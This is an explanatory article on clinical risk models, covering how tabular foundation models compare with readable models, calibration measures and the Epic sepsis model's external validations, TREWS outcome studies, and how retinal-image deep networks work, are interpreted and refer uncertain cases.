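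These results do not refute the Rashomon argument, because a leaderboard ranks only the models that existing programs can find, and more accurate readable models may exist for many of these tables. But a hospital has to choose among the models it can build, and for those the claim that intelligibility sacrifices almost no accuracy is weaker than it was in 2019. The ratings may slightly overstate how well the EBM performs as a readable model, because TabArena's entries average several fitted copies, whereas a hospital that wants a single set of graphs would use one.

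There are also reasons to be cautious about the pretrained models' results. Frank Hutter, one of TabArena's creators, also works for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN-3.5. Some pretrained models learn from real public tables, which might include the data sets later used to test them.

### Whether the gap holds for patients

TabArena splits each data set at random, so the test rows come from the same population as the training rows, but a hospital may use a model on patients from a later year or a different region. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets, includes tests on later data and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Based on the BeyondArena rankings that Cheng and colleagues reprint, TabPFN-3.5 should beat XGBoost on about 82% of data sets, compared with about 95% in TabArena (both calculated from the ratings). Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional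 neural networks still do better than its model on new groups, later data and very large tables. It also reports that, without tables of more than 100,000 rows, its model matches the best of these networks on new groups and later data. The BeyondArena rankings do not include the EBM.

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026, not peer reviewed) tests an earlier generation of pretrained models on patient records only. It reports that the models ranked well without tuning on 12 small and medium-sized data sets, but that boosted trees ranked higher on two large collections of intensive care records. Even logistic regression ranked above several neural networks designed for tables.

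The researchers blame the way some of these models handle large data sets, which is to pick out past patients who resemble the new one and learn from those. Intensive care records have many columns that are irrelevant to a given outcome, so the chosen patients may be similar in ways that don't matter. If the outcome is rare, few of them will have had it. The researchers trained a separate component to choose more relevant patients, and in their own tests it improved one pretrained model's average rank by AUC from 8.6 to 1.8.

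Ranking patients more accurately is also not enough if the predicted probabilities are wrong. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested calibration with simulated patients. In a simulation, researchers set each patient's true risk and can compare the prediction with it, whereas with real patients they can observe only whether the outcome happened. Ebrahim registered the plan, including the rules for calling one model better than another, before the main run.

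The study compares three pretrained models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a version of logistic regression that stays stable when few patients have the outcome. The 48 main scenarios combine four patterns of risk, outcome rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and training sets of 200 to 3,000 patients. The main measure is the average distance between the predicted risks and the true ones, after smoothing. Ebrahim counted two models as equivalent if they differed by less than one percentage point, or 0.3 points when the outcome rate was 3%.

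TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to logistic regression in 44 scenarios and better in four. Each of those four had 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six patients with the outcome. TabICLv2 was better than logistic regression in the same four scenarios and worse in four others. However, the equivalence margins were so wide that in 12 scenarios, even a model that gave every patient the true risk would have counted only as equivalent to logistic regression.

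Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, and the pretrained models did better on these. Each beat logistic regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of the scenarios it ran on, and none lost by that much in any scenario. The gains came mostly from small data sets with many inputs. A hospital with a few hundred records might therefore get better probabilities from a pretrained model, while one with several thousand can expect little or no gain.

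More records did not guarantee good calibration for any method. With 3,000 patients and an outcome rate of 10% or 30%, logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each produced a model that met Ebrahim's basic standard from only 63% to 83% of the simulated training sets. At an outcome rate of 3%, the share was 35% to 50%.

TabICLv2 did much worse, largely because one default setting makes its probabilities more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a true average risk of 3%, it predicted an average risk below 2.4%. When 10% of patients had the outcome, changing the setting from 0.9 to 1.0 raised the share of acceptable models from 8–13% to 62–71%. A hospital that used the default setting would have no reason to suspect the problem unless it compared the predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

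Ebrahim then used four real data sets, covering stroke, trauma, sepsis and intensive care. TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 again tended to be better calibrated than logistic regression when trained on few patients, and the advantage shrank as the number grew. No method stayed well calibrated when the outcome was much more or less common in the new population. In the sepsis data, the death rate was 4.9% among the patients used to build the models and 19% among those used to test them, and the average error was 12 to 14 percentage points. Adjusting the probabilities on 500 local patients reduced the error to about three points, while adjusting them on only 100 helped less.

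These results concern calibration, so a pretrained model could still be better at ranking patients. Ebrahim cites early clinical studies in which TabPFN ranked patients at least as well as logistic regression and boosted trees. One of them is *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah and colleagues, 2026). "Established" methods can include boosted trees, so a tie with them does not show that a readable model would do as well.

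Neither Ebrahim's study nor the benchmark on patient records includes an EBM, so neither makes the comparison that matters most to a hospital, between a good readable model and the newest pretrained ones on its own kind of patients. The 0.03 in the worked example comes from general tables, and the clinical evidence suggests that the pretrained models' advantage varies with the number of patients and the kind of records.

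### Why images, sound and free text are different

All these comparisons use data in which each column has a meaning on its own, so a doctor can judge whether a curve for age, for example, looks right. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, because the same shadow falls on different pixels if the patient stands slightly to the left. No curve for a single pixel could therefore describe pneumonia. Single measurements from a sound recording have the same problem. Words have meanings, but a word can mislead when read alone, since the phrase "no sign of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia" but reports its absence.

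Erickson and colleagues left out data sets made from images and similar sources where it was unclear that methods for tables were a sensible choice. A model for such data first has to combine the raw inputs into useful patterns, which deep networks learn to do from examples.

Turning an image into a table does not make the model readable. In one benchmark that Prior Labs uses, a neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and a second step compresses the list into 30 columns. Someone could fit an EBM to those columns and print a graph for each, but a doctor could not tell whether the graph for column 17 was wrong, because nobody knows what column 17 measures.

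## Hospital sepsis alerts: what happens when risk scores are badly calibrated

The most widely used sepsis alert in American hospitals began as a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for data in tables. Its vendor kept the formula secret, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in an American hospital have it, according to government figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing sepsis, so hospitals want software that warns them.

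### A simple formula that outsiders could not read

Epic Systems, which sells record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is at or above a threshold the hospital chooses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among the inputs. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company describing the output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". That wording leaves it unclear whether a score of 10 means a 10% risk.

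The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting random noise. Anyone with the list of weights could have seen how it calculated a patient's risk. It was opaque only because Epic kept it secret. COMPAS, a risk score used in the courts, is also secret.

That secrecy probably hid a fault in the model, which used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this was partly why the model performed poorly. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection. If clinicians had seen that the model gave weight to antibiotics, they could have questioned it, just as the pneumonia team questioned the asthma rule. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes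 an evaluation on 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when a warning was of little use.

### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. An alert meant a score of 6 or higher. The counts below come from their figures, some by subtraction:

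| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate about eight people to find one case. Doctors had already recognized many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

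A University of Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, told the university that the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and timed the onset of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had intervened.

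Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings and said the study had set a low alert threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model's first version and finds an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between sites.

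Wong, Otles and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is a separate fault from poor ranking and is measured and corrected differently.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a hospital compares a model's stated risks with what happened to 1,000 patients. In these invented data, the model states exactly twice the real risk:

| Stated risk | Patients | With sepsis | Observed rate | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
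|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 12% | 300 | 18 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 32% | 150 | 24 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| 72% | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | | 0.070 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model would put every point on the diagonal. These four points all lie below the diagonal, so the model overestimates risk. Real predictions take many values, so researchers group similar ones or draw a smooth curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. They mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs nearly 6,700 stays to collect 200 cases.

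The calibration intercept and slope summarise the curve in two numbers. The researcher converts each stated risk p into log odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a new logistic regression to the outcomes:

log odds of sepsis = a + b × L

The slope b should be 1. A lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. To estimate the intercept a, the researcher fixes b at 1. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall. In the invented data, the intercept is about −0.97 and the slope is about 0.80.

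Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |observed rateₖ − stated riskₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in group k and N is the total. The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 0.07, so the stated risks are wrong by seven percentage points on average. The ECE does not show whether the risks are too high or too low, and it can change depending on how patients are grouped.

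The Brier score works on individual patients instead of groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 for sepsis and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient with sepsis who had a stated risk of 12% adds (0.12 − 1)² = 0.7744 to the sum, and a patient without sepsis in the same row adds 0.12² = 0.0144. Adding up all 1,000 patients and dividing gives 0.070. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate patients, as a comparison of three models on the same patients shows:

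| Model | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled risks | 0.77 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Correct risks | 0.77 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 7% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.065 |

The doubled model has a worse Brier score than a model that tells everyone 7%, although it ranks patients much better.

### What doubled risks do to treatment

Suppose the doctors agree to start treatment at a risk of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless treatments for each true case. With correct risks, they would treat the last two groups, a total of 200 patients, of whom 42 have sepsis. The doubled model also puts the second group above the threshold, because it gives a risk of 12% for patients whose real risk is 6%. The doctors therefore treat another 300 people, of whom 18 have sepsis and 282 do not. That is nearly 16 needless treatments per true case, compared with the agreed limit of nine. In general, doctors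 using the doubled model would treat everyone with a real risk between 5% and 10%, even though these patients fall below the agreed threshold.

The 18 extra patients with sepsis do benefit, so the overall result depends on how doctors weigh that benefit against needlessly treating the other 282. Decision curve analysis takes this weighting from the treatment threshold. At a 10% threshold, each needless treatment counts as one-ninth of a true case, so the "net benefit" is the number of true cases treated minus one-ninth of the number of needless treatments. For the correct risks it is 42 − 158/9, or about 24 cases per 1,000 patients. For the doubled risks it is 60 − 440/9, or about 11, which is less than half as much.

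A model that estimated every risk at half its real value would cause the opposite error. It would estimate the third group's risk at 8% instead of 16%, and the 24 people with sepsis in that group would go untreated.

A hospital that knew its model doubled every risk could raise its alert threshold from 10% to 20%. Hospitals often can adjust sepsis alerts this way, using their own records to choose a threshold, so a badly calibrated score can still trigger sensible alerts. The score does harm when a doctor reads it as a probability, or when a hospital copies a threshold from somewhere else.

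### Why calibration breaks and how hospitals repair it

A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may be badly calibrated at another. In the 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland to 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. Suppose a model calibrated at the Oregon hospital is used at MetroHealth. If patients with sepsis have the same mix of symptoms at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the odds of sepsis for any given set of symptoms are about 3.4 times lower at MetroHealth. A patient there with a predicted risk of 10% would have a real risk of about 3%.

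Differences in how hospitals take measurements also distort predicted risks. Overfitting does too, because a model that learns random noise from too few patients makes predictions that are too extreme. Calibration changes over time because referral patterns and treatments change.

These causes can work against each other. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. A higher disease rate would normally make a model's risk estimates too low, but these were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). A hospital therefore cannot work out the correction from the disease rate alone and has to check the predictions against its own patients' outcomes.

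The smallest repair is to change the model's constant so that the average stated risk matches the local rate. A fuller repair replaces each patient's log odds L with a + b × L, where a and b are the intercept and slope from the calibration regression. Fitted together on the invented data, a and b are about −1.19 and 0.80. The stated risks of 4%, 12%, 32% and 72% become 2.3%, 5.8%, 14% and 39%. The highest is still about three points too high, because a straight-line correction in log odds cannot exactly undo a doubling of probability, but all four groups are now on the correct side of the 10% threshold. Temperature scaling, a common repair for deep networks, changes only the slope.

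Recalibration of this kind leaves the ranking of patients unchanged as long as b is positive, so the AUC stays at 0.77. It could not have improved the first Epic model's ranking either. The model's probabilities might have become accurate on average, but its AUC would still have been 0.63, and the same 18% of stays would have had the highest scores. To change the ranking, developers have to re-estimate the individual weights, as researchers did with the coronary model, or build a new model.

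Calibration also needs repeated checks. Developers of the established risk scores in cardiac surgery re-estimate them periodically, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checks and recalibrates a model at Mount Sinai in New York, and notes that few studies examine models after hospitals have started using them. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) argues that vendors should commit to a level of calibration. Hospitals would check it every year, overall and within subgroups, and a material decline would lead to recalibration, an investigation or suspension of the model.

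### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

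| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same systems. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But this improvement is weak evidence for complex models, because Epic also changed how it defined sepsis and let hospitals retrain the model, and the same changes might have improved a logistic regression too.

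Thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one hospital cannot safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

Some of the figures may overstate the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the test excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that occurred in that period. The alerts were also live during the study. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help a patient meet the definition. The researchers think this probably had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

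In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used.

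The model's probabilities were much less reliable than its ranking of patients. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 under the sepsis definition used to train the model, which 2.9% of patients met. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower ECE, 0.029, so an ECE means little unless the reader knows how common the outcome is.

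The number of false alarms also depends on what researchers count. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the version without local training in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. The second method checked the model's predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

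The usual method favours the model because it uses the time sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. It also ignores false alerts that patients triggered earlier in their stay if they later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger a false alert. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, though they also depend on the chosen time window.

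Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alerts suppressed later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

### TREWS and the question of whether alerts save lives

None of these studies tested whether the Epic model reduces deaths. Researchers have examined that question for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was trained on five years of records from three hospitals. It sends an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, and clinicians record their own judgement of each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits, or about 7%. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts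 they evaluated. The first Epic model's figure was 12%, but the two are not directly comparable because the clinicians who confirmed TREWS alerts had already seen the warning.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) followed patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

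The study was prospective but did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Doctors may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival regardless of the software. Patients with a slow response may have had other illnesses that hid the sepsis and made death more likely. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Every patient in the comparison had a TREWS alert, so the study measured the benefit of responding to the alert promptly. Some of those patients might have received equally prompt care without TREWS.

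Randomised trials would remove most of these doubts, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of systems for emergency departments, found that only three of 11 studies measured clinical outcomes, and one of those three was randomised. In that trial, at a single hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

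## Retinal photographs: why deep networks are hard to read and how they can refer doubtful images

Unlike the first Epic sepsis model, a deep network remains hard to understand even when its developers publish every weight. Research on retinal photographs helps explain why, and has also tested whether a confidence score can identify the images a network is likely to get wrong.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 103 million people affected in 2020. Early detection can prevent loss of sight, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and grade each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Patients at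 grade 2 or above normally go to an eye specialist.

### One photograph's path through a network

Delavari and colleagues used VGG16, an older network design that is simple enough to follow. It takes a photograph reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, multiplies the patch's 27 values by 27 weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative total with zero:

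output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b)

The filter repeats this calculation at every position, so a small red spot produces the same response wherever it is in the eye. The first layer's filters produce 64 new images, called feature maps. Each filter in the second layer works on these maps instead of the photograph and combines 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 values at a time. The network has 13 such layers and halves the width and height of the maps at five points, which leaves 512 maps of 7 × 7 values. Three more layers of weighted sums reduce these 25,088 numbers to two scores, one for each possible answer, such as "refer" and "do not refer".

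With two possible answers, the network has about 134 million weights and constants. Reading them at one per second would take more than four years.

### Why reading the weights tells a person little

The first layer is fairly easy to understand, because its filters typically respond to an edge or a colour. But a filter in the last of the 13 layers has 4,608 weights, each applied to the output of an earlier filter, so the meaning of a weight depends on the layers before it. The pneumonia model's 56 graphs were different, because a doctor could check the graph for age without knowing the other terms.

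It would help if each unit of a network stood for one recognisable thing, such as a haemorrhage. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, explain why this usually fails. Training rewards a network for representing more features than it has units, so features have to share units, an arrangement called superposition. In this invented example, two units represent three features of a photograph:

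| Feature in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 1 | 0 |
| Fatty deposit | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Glare from the camera | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can still separate them. To detect a fatty deposit, it calculates −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2, which gives about 1 for a deposit and −0.5 for either of the others, and then sets negative results to zero. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But a person who examines unit 1 finds the same value for a fatty deposit, which is a sign of disease, and for glare, which is not. The deposit is also spread over both units, so no one can find it in a single place. Real networks spread an unknown number of features over thousands of units in this way.

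### Inferring a patient's sex from the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with software that required no programming. The result depends heavily on the data. Poplin's network learned from nearly 1.8 million photographs and Korot's from about 174,000, while a network that Delavari's group trained on about 3,300 reached only 0.73. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients.

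Predicting sex from retinal photographs is a useful research task because the networks succeeded at it when nobody could say which features they used, and researchers could then try to find out. The prediction has no diagnostic value, since the clinic already knows the patient's sex.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps from a sex-predicting network only as a source of guesses. They listed every difference the maps suggested, measured each one on 100 new photographs, and used another 400 to test the differences that held up. Men had a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and a more branched network of blood vessels. The differences were small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.3 of a standard deviation, which alone would give an AUC of about 0.58 if the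 measurements followed a bell curve. These features are probably only part of what the best networks use, and a 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

But doctors could learn the features once somebody had named them. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari's group tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance but did significantly better after training on the new features.

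### Heat maps and how to test them

A common way to make a heat map is Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps of the last filter layer. For each map Aₖ, the method calculates how much the score for the chosen answer would rise if the values in the map rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

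In VGG16 the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each covering a block of 16 × 16 pixels. To get finer detail, Delavari and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this grid by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces positive influences back to individual pixels. In patients with retinopathy, the maps highlighted the macula (the centre of the retina) for women, and the optic disc and outer vessels for men. The researchers suggest that women might be at more risk of swelling in the macula and men of abnormal vessel growth. They acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, because the maps do not identify which lesions the network used.

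The fine detail in heat maps is also open to doubt. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This erased what the network had learned, so any heat map that depended on that learning should have changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real link between image and label to learn. Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the later layers became random. Some maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

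The sharpest edges in a retina are the blood vessels and the rim of the optic disc, so such a method would produce a medically plausible map even from a network that had learned nothing. The broad difference between the men's and women's maps may still be real, because it could come from the Grad-CAM part. To find out, researchers need to measure the eyes, as the same group did in 2023.

### Shortcuts

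A network can classify images correctly for reasons unrelated to disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different collections, so a network could do well by recognising which collection an image came from. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

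Heat maps were useful in this case because they highlighted the edges of the image and the letters marking left or right, where no sign of pneumonia could be. They help less when the shortcut lies inside the lungs, such as a difference in contrast between two machines, because the highlighted area then looks reasonable. The researchers therefore trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays until they resembled those in the other group, and looked at what it changed.

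Shortcuts, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, are real patterns in the data that mislead when a model is used. The pneumonia team could read its rule as a sentence, but researchers found the COVID-19 shortcuts only by testing the networks elsewhere and looking for the cause. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, warn that networks can also exploit scanner signatures and the way hospitals crop their images.

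### What newer methods can read

Interpretability researchers have recently tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the example above, it would ideally replace the two shared units with three separate features. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied the method to a network trained on mammograms and their reports. Some of the features were active mostly where radiologists had marked a mass or suspicious calcium deposits, and others pointed to confounding factors that affected the network's predictions.

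That is more informative than a heat map, because it suggests what the network detected as well as showing where. It is still far from a readable model, because somebody has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it, and a list of recognisable features does not rule out a harmful one that the method missed or nobody could name. A hospital cannot yet use these methods to check a retinal network the way a careful team can check a set of graphs.

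### Turning an output into a confidence score

Since people cannot check the reasoning, much depends on whether the network's confidence is reliable. The simplest confidence score comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁ for disease and z₀ for no disease into a probability:

p(disease) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀))

If z₁ is 4 and z₀ is 0, the probability is 98.2%, but the formula does not ensure that this is a calibrated risk. Training penalises a network by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. This penalty never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce it by making its scores more extreme.

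*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, while a small network from the 1990s was not. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides all scores by one number, T, chosen using images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the probability falls from 98.2% to 88.1%. The new confidence would be correct if the network was right on 88% of such images. On a benchmark of everyday images, the method reduced one 110-layer network's expected calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about one. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reported that some of the newest and most accurate image networks were also among the best calibrated.

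Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence without changing its answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) applied it to a retinal network and reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.019, apparently on the same images used to choose the temperature. The network missed 17 patients who needed referral and raised 27 false alarms both before and after scaling. When there are only two possible answers, scaling also keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so a clinic that refers the least confident 20% would refer the same patients either way.

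To change that order, researchers measure how much the answer depends on chance in training. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. If they leave it on and run the same photograph through the network many times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. An ensemble instead uses the spread of answers from several separately trained networks, which takes more computing.

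Suppose that the average probability for two photographs is 50%. For the first, every run gives 50%. For the second, half the runs give 1% and half give 99%. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, separate the two cases using entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a 50% probability and 0 for certainty:

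H(average p) = average H(p) + disagreement between runs

The total uncertainty is 1 for both photographs. For the first, all of it is outcome uncertainty, which can arise when a blurred image fits either answer. For the second, the average entropy is 0.08, and the other 0.92 is model uncertainty, which more training images of that kind might reduce. Both photographs should go to a specialist, so Band and colleagues use the total to decide which images to refer.

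### Letting a network leave cases to a specialist

Selective prediction means that a network answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and refers the other cases to a person. The answered share is the fraction of cases it handles itself. To judge the confidence score, researchers sort the test images by confidence and plot the error rate among answered images against the answered share. These are invented results for 1,000 photographs:

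| Answered share | Referred | Errors among answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

If the clinic referred photographs at random, the error rate on the rest would stay at about 8%, however many it referred. Any improvement on 8% therefore measures how much the confidence score helps. Even with a good score, some errors have high confidence. If the clinic referred 200 photographs, no specialist would look at the 20 errors among the rest.

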